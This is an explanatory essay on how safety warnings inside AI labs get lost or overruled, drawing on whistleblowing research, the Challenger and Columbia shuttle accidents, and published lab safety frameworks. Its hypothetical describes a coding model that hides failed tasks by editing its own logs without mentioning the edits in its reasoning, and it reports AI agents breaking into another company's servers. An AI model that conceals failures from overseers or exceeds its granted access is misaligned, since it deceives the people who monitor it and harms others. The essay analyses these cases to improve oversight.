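# Why internal safety memos at AI labs fail to change decisions, and when researchers go public

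## What happens to a safety concern after a researcher writes it down?

In an internal safety memo, an employee of an AI company warns colleagues or superiors that a system, or how the company builds or uses it, could cause serious harm. These companies, usually called AI labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train large AI models, sell access to them, and employ researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in them. A safety finding is a technical result or observation that points to serious harm, and escalation means passing it to people with more authority.

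Only some safety memos lead to a change. Occasionally, someone whose warnings had little effect leaves and says so publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team (its group for controlling AI systems more capable than people), resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and had reached "a breaking point". The public heard his account of the dispute only as he left.

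### One memo, five readers

A hypothetical lab is three weeks away from releasing a model that writes and runs computer code. A researcher on the evaluation team gives the model 200 programming tasks while a script logs everything it does. In 12 of the 200 runs, the model fails a task and then edits the log to hide the failure. The previous model did this once in 200 runs. In 9 of the 12 cases, the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working toward an answer, doesn't mention the edit. This suggests poor monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell from such reasoning what a model is doing and why.

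The researcher writes a four-page memo describing the test and offering two explanations: the model may have learned to hide failures, or an instruction to "leave the workspace clean" may have prompted the edits. She recommends that the lab repeat the test without that phrase before releasing the model, and that it take away the model's permission to change its own logs.

Her manager reads the memo first. He can give her more computing time, ask for a larger sample, forward the memo to the safety team, or leave it until after the launch. Asking for more evidence is reasonable, because with 12 cases in 200 the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10% (a 95% confidence interval), and the odd instruction is a weakness in the test. But collecting that evidence takes time, and the release date stays the same.

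Suppose he forwards it. The safety team can rerun the test and propose a fix, and it will compare the finding with the company's safety framework. This is a set of published rules that link a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards and named decision makers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core rule this way: if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. The paper compares twelve companies' frameworks and finds that most concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commit to very little on finding unknown risks. In the imaginary lab, edited logs match none of the framework's thresholds. The team can still ask for a delay, but it has to argue for one from the memo alone.

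The third reader is a committee that advises on releases. It works from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically rest on one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The memo is a problem for the third claim, and also for the second because many safeguards depend on accurate logs. In this lab the committee can't delay a release itself, but it can send the safety case back to its authors, pass the memo upward with a recommendation to delay, or note the finding and recommend release.

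Executives hold the decision right, meaning the recognised power to approve, delay or stop a training run, a release or a policy. By the time a researcher's memo reaches them, someone has probably cut it to a paragraph. They know things the researcher doesn't, such as the results of other tests, promises to customers and the likely date of a rival's launch. They can order a fix, postpone the release, ask for another week of tests, take the question to the board, or go ahead.

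The board of directors can question or even replace the chief executive, but directors depend heavily on the information executives choose to give them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the board should also hear from internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to it. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

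A memo can be lost at each handover, even if no one tries to hide it. Near and Miceli, drawing on earlier research into how employees communicate with superiors, note in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) that messages flow less freely when the parties are further apart or the chain between them has more links. Hypothetically, if each reader forwards four in five safety memos, about half reach the executives after three handovers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and about two in five reach the board after a fourth.

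### A memo informs but does not bind

The memo does not create a duty to act at any of these steps. Its readers learn of the concern, but what they do about it depends on their authority and the company's rules.

This is partly by design. Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is especially popular in finance. The people who provide the product have ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. A second group supports, monitors and challenges them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement for the board. A safety team fits most naturally into the second group, so it can challenge the people providing the product but doesn't have ultimate responsibility for the risks. There is a case for this arrangement, because if any researcher could stop a release with a four-page memo, a single faulty test could block one.

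The arrangement works only if whoever makes the decision has to answer the challenge. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most published frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median company scored 18% on their 65 criteria. Those scores measure what companies wrote down, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

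### Four outcomes

Suppose the lab releases the model on schedule and leaves the log permission in place. Four different things could have happened, but they all look the same to the researcher, who sees only that she warned the lab and it went ahead.

The people who could have acted on the memo may never have read it. Perhaps it went no further than the researcher's manager, or reached the executives only as a line in the annex to a forty-page summary.

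Executives may have read the memo and not believed it. One might think that the instruction about a clean workspace explains the edits, or he might distrust the author's motives. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020), which concerns warnings to governments, says that experts judge a claim by its method and evidence, while decision-makers receive warnings from every side, typically tied to requests for spending, and learn to look for the interest behind each one. This contrast seems to apply to AI labs too, since a safety team that asks for more time and computing power is open to the same suspicion. Disbelief can also be justified, for example if the edits stop once the researcher removes the instruction about a clean workspace.

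Executives may believe a safety memo and still decide that something else outweighs it. They might accept that the model sometimes edits its logs, but judge the likely harm small and think a month's delay would lose the company an important contract. The researcher may find this outrageous, but she can ask whoever made the decision for their reasons.

Alternatively, everyone may have accepted the finding but nobody acted, which leaves the researcher with no decision to appeal. The safety team assumed that the engineers would remove the permission, while the engineers waited for an instruction. The committee's minutes read "follow up after launch", with no name beside it.

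A remedy for one of these outcomes can be useless for another. More test runs might persuade someone who doubts the finding, but they won't help if nobody opened the memo or if everybody already accepts the finding. The outcomes can also occur together, as when a manager believes the memo and an executive never sees it.

Researchers outside AI have drawn similar distinctions. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of violent conflict and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. "Fail to act" covers both warnings that were outweighed by other priorities and warnings that nobody was responsible for acting on. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman come closer to separating the two in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*. They argue that preventing a foreseeable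 disaster requires people to recognise the threat, prioritise it and then mobilise against it. An outweighed memo fails at the prioritising step, and a memo that everybody accepts but nobody acts on fails at the mobilising step. Both schemes apply to AI labs only by analogy, and they don't show how often each outcome occurs there.

### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

A researcher whose memo has changed nothing can keep trying or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these options their standard names, voice and exit, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. In a later summary, *Exit and voice* (2008), he defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication, and added that the two are not mutually exclusive. Leike combined them when he left and urged the remaining staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for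 what you're building".

A researcher who stays and argues openly against the release inside the company is engaging in internal dissent, which can be quite ordinary. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the two sides disagreed about the reasons, but both described open argument about safety as normal there. The researchers wrote that until the dismissals they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that such debates "happen every day", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

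Whistleblowing is a narrower idea. Near and Miceli define it as a current or former member of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to act on them. On their account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to work through someone else. Some scholars count only disclosure outside the organisation, while others include an internal complaint if it goes to somebody besides the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli's definition covers both internal and external disclosure.

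The invented memo is probably not whistleblowing by this definition, at least at first. It reports a danger and suggests an improvement, and Near and Miceli exclude suggestions about conduct that a member of an organization merely dislikes. The researcher would become a whistleblower if the lab then assured a regulator that no test had found tampering and she told the board that this was false. This boundary is a problem for AI because a practice can be dangerous without breaking any law or company rule. A workable definition for AI labs therefore has to cover disclosures of danger as well as wrongdoing.

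Near and Miceli also break the process into decisions. The observer decides whether the conduct is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the conduct and, separately, whether to punish the person who reported it. It can therefore stop the conduct and still retaliate, or do neither.

### Routes out of the company

People commonly raise concerns internally before going outside. Near and Miceli cite case studies by Alan Westin in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves loyal employees and went outside only after they had complained internally and been rebuffed and punished. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, an article in *Current Sociology*, gives the example of Susan Ray, who reported internally that a nurse at a hospital was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. When that produced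 no result, she took the matter to the professional regulator in Ontario.

An AI researcher has roughly six such routes, though contracts and the law limit what she may disclose on each.

- A regulator can investigate and sometimes impose a fine. Under California's SB-53, Stelling and colleagues note, a large developer risks up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.
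- A legislator can hold hearings, demand documents and propose new law. This is slow when the release is three weeks away.
- An outside evaluator can test a model or examine an incident independently, usually with the company's cooperation. OpenAI brought in one such body, the nonprofit METR, after its AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Contact with evaluators can itself become a matter of dispute. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, while OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
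- A journalist can check the account with other people and may be able to publish it without naming the source.
- An open letter lets several people speak together, some of them anonymously. Its authors may still be aiming at readers inside the company. The three dismissed researchers published theirs but addressed it to OpenAI's board members and its internal oversight bodies.
- A resignation statement joins exit to voice. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, published a long one in October 2024. As Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that the company had placed growing limits on what he could say in published research. He also hoped to be more convincing from outside, since warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

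The press, open letters and published resignation statements are public channels, but a report to a regulator or a conversation with an evaluator can remain confidential.

### Which memos outsiders get to see

Almost everything known about failed memos at AI labs comes from people who went public. A memo that worked usually leaves no public trace, because the lab can remove a permission or delay a release by a week with little obligation to tell anyone. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI researchers, along with one current and one former Google DeepMind researcher, signed an open letter complaining that companies have "only weak obligations" to share risk information with governments, "and none with civil society" (quoted in OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI*, 2024).

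The result is a selection problem. Suppose researchers at each of two labs write 100 memos in a year, and 80 lead to a change at the first lab but only 20 at the second. If one in ten of the disappointed authors goes public, outsiders hear of two memos from the first lab and eight from the second, all of which failed. Unless they know how many memos the researchers wrote, they can't tell which lab is more responsive.

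Public cases are still good evidence of how a warning can fail, but they don't reliably show how often that happens. They also tend to be one-sided, since companies often decline to discuss individual employees. The older literature has the same weakness. Near and Miceli remarked that most case studies of whistleblowing dealt with people who had taken their complaints outside their organizations. Westin's loyal employees are an example, since someone whose internal complaint succeeded had no reason to become a case study.

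A better method is to survey a random sample of staff. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations to compare people who had reported wrongdoing they saw with people who had seen it and kept quiet. Employees were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was serious and when the evidence was convincing. The results are four decades old and rely partly on self-reports. A similar survey of AI labs would have to ask about danger as well as wrongdoing, and about what happened to each memo.

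## Why can a sound warning be rejected for its form?

AI labs seldom publish the memos and slides behind a disputed decision. The record is much fuller for NASA's two fatal space shuttle accidents, because official investigators questioned both the people who gave the warnings and those who rejected them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Each accident killed seven people. Post (2014), in *Space Shuttle Case Studies*, remarks that the two accidents have led to many papers on engineering ethics. Before each accident, engineers had pointed to the danger, and managers had wanted a kind of evidence that the engineers couldn't supply.

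These two cases show in detail how a warning can fail after it has reached someone who is listening. Neither they nor the public cases from AI labs can show how often warnings fail.

### Boisjoly's memo of July 1985

Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each of the six "field joints" between segments held in the burning gas. If the primary ring failed to seal, only the secondary ring could contain the gas. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, this meant a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew.

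The rings kept coming back from flights damaged. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that the primary ring in one of the nozzle joints had never sealed and that hot gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. On July 31, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean "loss of human life".

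Boisjoly's memo is hard to fault as writing, since he named the part, the mechanism and the consequence. It also had an effect. In a notebook entry that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he wrote that an attempt to form a team to fix the seals had "virtually failed" on July 19. After the memo, Thiokol officially formed the team he had asked for, and it first met on August 15. He hadn't asked anyone to stop the flights, and they continued.

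Four days after that meeting, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters. They called the seals critical and recommended faster work on them but, according to the Presidential Commission, also judged it safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. In October, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the seal work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

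Boisjoly's boss stamped the July memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Commission in February 1986. Ethicists have since used that disclosure to test theories of whistleblowing.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the next morning's planned launch was about 26°F. On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation, and hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black.

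The engineers explained that when a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint open within a fraction of a second, and the ring has to spring outward to stay against the metal. Cold rubber springs back slowly. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's earlier bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

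They presented about fourteen charts in a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site that began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA shouldn't launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Another participant pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F the previous October. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the colder flight had left far more soot. When someone asked again for data, he had only the charts, though he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more measurements of the rings' resilience.

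Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, also objected that Thiokol's temperature limit was new. NASA checked each launch against a list of limits, the Launch Commit Criteria, which included none for joint temperature. Mulloy later told the Commission that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

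Some of this criticism was fair. The figure of 53°F marked the limit of past experience, and nobody had measured the temperature at which the joint would fail. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued for a delay that night, yet he testified that he could see why NASA took issue with 53°F. He couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he thought was the lowest temperature at which anyone had claimed the motor would work. Boisjoly had also reused one of his main charts unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington, where it had set out the reasons for continuing to fly, so a manager who remembered it could reasonably ask what was new.

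Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs, and each stopped when he felt he wasn't getting through. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the line to recommend the launch. The company still considered temperature a concern but now called the data inconclusive.

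### Who had to prove what

When the Commission's chairman asked Lund why he had changed his mind, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening it was expected to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. He said he had noticed the reversal only several days later. Boisjoly described the meeting in the same way.

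A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before an institution acts and which side must supply it. By Lund's account, the burden of supplying it switched sides during a telephone call, without anyone announcing the change. This matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Inconclusive data about cold joints would have stopped the launch under the usual rule, but allowed it under the rule Lund and Boisjoly felt they faced. The manager in the invented AI lab who asks for a larger sample without moving the release date has made a similar choice, perhaps without noticing.

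The case for launching was incomplete too. Mulloy could cite two tests in which a full-size O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but under questioning he agreed that neither test used an actual joint. If Marshall's managers had carried the burden of proof, this gap would have counted against them, just as Boisjoly's lack of a number counted against him.

The managers remembered the evening differently. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy said nobody had been restrained from speaking, and Mason said Marshall's remarks hadn't made much difference to his thinking. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". If so, the form of the evidence only partly explains the reversal. But it probably made the reversal easier, because managers who wanted to please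 NASA could tell themselves that the engineers hadn't made their case.

### Were the charts at fault?

NASA officials said they hadn't accepted the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Edward Tufte, a well-known writer on the display of data, later placed much of the blame on the engineers. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he faulted them for not using more convincing graphics, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996). One of his main complaints was that the charts arranged the O-ring data by launch date rather than by temperature, the critical factor, according to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*.

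The Commission's own analysis gives this complaint some force. On the night of the teleconference, the managers compared only the flights on which the rings had suffered heat damage. There were seven of these, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The Commission then added the flights that had come back clean. All four launches at 63°F or below had caused damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (The twenty include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so a stricter count is three of nineteen.)

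If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. Even so, the full set of flights shows a clear pattern, which was hidden when the undamaged flights were left out.

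In the final version of their reply, Boisjoly and three co-authors (Robison et al., 2002) said that Tufte had misread what the engineers knew and what they were arguing. The testimony supports their account of the argument. The engineers' main claim that night was that cold slows the ring, and that a slow ring may let gas past before it seals. A graph that counts every kind of damage addresses this timing problem only indirectly. The temperatures are also easy to mix up, since the 53°F limit was for the O-rings and the 26°F forecast was for the air. Vice mentions a critic who disputed the accuracy of Tufte's redrawn graph.

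Even so, Tufte seems right that a plot of every flight would have answered the objection about the launch at 75°F, an objection that badly hurt the engineers' case. It's much less clear that the engineers are to blame for not making one. They had about six hours to prepare, and Marshall had access to the same flight records. Under NASA's usual rule, the people who wanted to launch would have had to show that the cold was harmless, and they didn't draw the plot either.

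### What the flight records could support

NASA demanded numbers from Boisjoly but distrusted probabilistic risk analysis, the usual way of producing them. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), which argues that the agency's resistance to the method contributed to the accident.

The records from earlier shuttle launches were enough to estimate the risk to Challenger. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only the 23 earlier launches with usable records to estimate the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint temperature for the launch. They put it at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

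A worked example from the US National Research Council shows how one gets from damaged rings to a figure of this kind. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* starts with the chance *p* that hot gas erodes the primary ring in any one joint. Fitting a curve to the earlier flights gives roughly

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*,

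where *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 31°F, *p* is about 95%. At 60°F it is about 13%.

Erosion alone doesn't destroy a shuttle, so the committee also estimated the chances of the later steps in the failure. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 primary rings that showed erosion, and in 2 of those 7 cases it had also eroded the secondary ring. No eroded secondary ring had failed completely in flight, so the chance of that last step has to come from engineering judgement. If it is 25%, one of the values the committee used as an illustration, the chance of failure in one joint at 31°F is 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × 0.25, or about 2%. With six joints, the chance that at least one fails is about 11%. The same calculation for 60°F gives about 1.6%. If Boisjoly's "jump ball" is taken literally as 50%, the risk at 31°F is above 20%.

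These estimates are rough. The committee offered its model only as an illustration, and with the 25% assumption its 90% interval ran from 1% to nearly 12%. Both analyses were done after the accident and extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. Still, the two calculations, both based on pre-accident records, gave strikingly similar figures.

To turn the risk into a decision, let *L* be the cost of losing the shuttle and its crew, and *D* the cost of a delay. Using the 1989 figures, launching at once has an expected cost of 0.13*L*. Waiting for 60°F costs 0.02*L* + *D*. Waiting is better when

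0.13*L* > 0.02*L* + *D*, or 0.11*L* > *D*,

which means whenever a loss is more than about nine times as bad as a delay. The statisticians gave both percentages as minimums, so the difference of 11 points is a working figure. Suppose instead that the risk was only 1%, the bottom of the committee's range, and that waiting would have removed it. Then a loss would have to be more than 100 times as bad as a delay. For seven lives and a spacecraft against a wait of hours or days, even that condition seems easy to meet.

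Mulloy could reply that *D* was larger than this. At the first teleconference that afternoon, Thiokol had favoured a delay until noon or later the next day, but a permanent limit of 53°F might, as he put it, have prevented a launch until April. That is a serious argument against adopting a permanent rule late at night, but a weak one against waiting for a warmer day and settling the rule afterwards.

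Lund thought he had to meet a different standard, which can be represented as a rule that managers postpone a launch only if failure is at least 95% likely. At that threshold, waiting for 60°F would reduce the risk by 93 percentage points, so the rule makes sense only if the destruction of Challenger is barely worse than a postponed launch, about 1.08 times as bad.

Requiring engineers to prove every part safe beyond doubt wouldn't work either, because the shuttle would never have flown. Weighing the risk against the two costs avoids both extremes and lets people act on a danger that probably won't materialise. At a 13% risk, Challenger would have survived about seven times in eight. The engineers' warning would have been just as sound then, but many people would have taken the safe flight as proof that it was wrong.

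### How damage became acceptable

By January 1986, O-ring damage was common. Before each flight, technicians checked the joints for leaks with pressurised gas, which could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. The Commission found that as technicians raised the pressure of this check in the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the check could contribute to the damage, but they accepted this because they wanted to be sure that each joint could seal.

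The sociologist Diane Vaughan centred *The Challenger Launch Decision* on this history. It was published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She called what happened the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to treat as normal something that departs from their own earlier standard. The designers expected no erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers studied it and worked out how much a ring could tolerate. The next shuttle came back safely, so that amount became the new expectation, until a flight exceeded it and the process began again. On Vaughan's account, this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. She also argued that the engineers lost the argument in the teleconference partly because people in their technical culture trusted measurements and gave little weight to impressions from inspecting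 hardware.

The Commission's evidence fits much of this. Mulloy agreed with a commissioner who suggested that NASA's criteria for flight had risen along with the damage. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made gas more likely to get past the rings, and judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". At NASA's top-level review two weeks later, a single reference to the damage as acceptable had replaced the detailed analysis, and the point about cold was missing.

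The way NASA recorded the O-ring problem made it harder to see. After the severe damage of April 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on future launches, then waived it before every flight. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although his team was still looking for a solution. He told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but as a result the final reviews showed no open constraint.

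The most important objection to Vaughan's account is that the damage never became normal to everyone. Boisjoly's July memo called the policy of flying "without fear of failure" a mistake, and Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors. If people inside the same culture could see the danger, the culture can't fully explain why others missed it. Her account can also make it seem as though nobody was responsible, even though Mulloy signed the waivers and Lund changed his recommendation. The Commission was more critical, and said that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety.

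Third, learning from experience can look very much like normalisation. Tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, and the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. Engineers who relax a limit after such a result have learned something. But they could infer little from that margin about cold rubber, and the April damage, at 0.171 inches, was almost double their model's maximum of 0.090 inches. It helps to check whether people set the limit before they saw the result or moved it afterwards.

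Vaughan's account seems best at explaining why flying had become the default, so that the engineers had to argue against it on the final evening. The Commission's emphasis on an important customer better explains why Lund gave way within half an hour.

### Columbia and the missing requirement

NASA repeated the reversal 17 years later. About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so the engineers assessing the damage wanted to use military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit.

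The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether there was a formal requirement for the images. None of them could point to one, and she ended the effort.

The engineers who most needed the pictures had requested them through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. In the Board's view, this made the request look to managers like a matter of engineering interest rather than an operational need. NASA later created formal procedures for dissent, but in 2003 an engineer's request could be rejected for using the wrong channel before anyone had considered its merits.

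The demand for a requirement was also circular. The engineers had to prove that the damage threatened the flight to show that the pictures were mandatory, but they needed the pictures to prove it. The Board observed that they had to prove the situation unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove it safe. Their position was harder than Boisjoly's in one respect, because the managers who wanted better evidence also refused the means of getting it.

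Without images, engineers at Boeing, a contractor, estimated the damage with a model based on tests with much smaller projectiles. In the headline of one slide, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model probably overstated the damage. The last lines, in smaller type, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test projectiles as 3 cubic inches, a 640-fold difference.

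Tufte criticised this slide too, and the Board printed his analysis in its report. His complaint is stronger here than it was for Challenger. Everyone at the 1986 teleconference understood that Thiokol's engineers were recommending against the launch, however poor their charts were. But a manager who read only the top half of the Boeing slide would have thought the test results were good news.

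## What form must a safety finding take to count inside an AI lab?

Thiokol's engineers learned what NASA would accept as evidence while they were arguing with it about a launch. AI labs have tried to settle this beforehand with safety frameworks, which set out which tests they run, which results should worry them, and which documents go to the people who decide. Researchers have a much easier time when their findings fit into one of those documents.

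### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask for

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join this list, a risk must meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track it. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them.

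If the scores stay below the thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. If a model does reach a dangerous level, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk.

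OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, centers on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers how a model could cause a catastrophe, the test results and other evidence, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its systems won't cause particular kinds of catastrophe, though it doesn't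 promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. Staff comment on the draft report, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and then to the board. A researcher's objection can therefore reach the board, provided it concerns something in the report.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. "Early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to each level, and the model should cross an alert threshold before reaching the level itself. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable.

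The researcher who caught a model editing its own logs would have a different task at each company. At OpenAI she could point to the Safeguards Report, because OpenAI lists a log the model can't edit as a possible protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions). But OpenAI requires that report only for models that have reached a dangerous level in one of the three areas. At Anthropic, log editing is clearly relevant to the misalignment part of the Risk Report. But the model is due for release in three weeks, and the next report could be months away unless the model is so much more capable than its predecessors that Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis. Under Google DeepMind's published rules for accepting a risk, what a model tends to do matters mainly after tests have shown that it can do something dangerous.

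### How a finding can damage a safety case

A safety case gives researchers more claims to challenge with an awkward finding. The format comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The writer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model is acceptably safe to release", divides it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows this pattern. Its discussion of misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

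A threshold test only shows whether a score is above or below a set limit. With a safety case, a researcher can ask which claim her finding weakens. No threshold covers the edited logs, but they weaken any claim that relies on accurate logs.

Like NASA's usual rule, the format also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe, so a gap in the evidence counts against release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

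How much a safety case helps depends on how strictly the lab judges it. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A lab's employees usually both write the safety case and judge it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

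### Findings that fit badly

Suppose a model fails a safety test if its score reaches 60%, and three successive models pass with scores of 20%, 35% and 50%. A researcher can see that the next one will probably fail, but she has no failed test to report. The labs make some allowance for this. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

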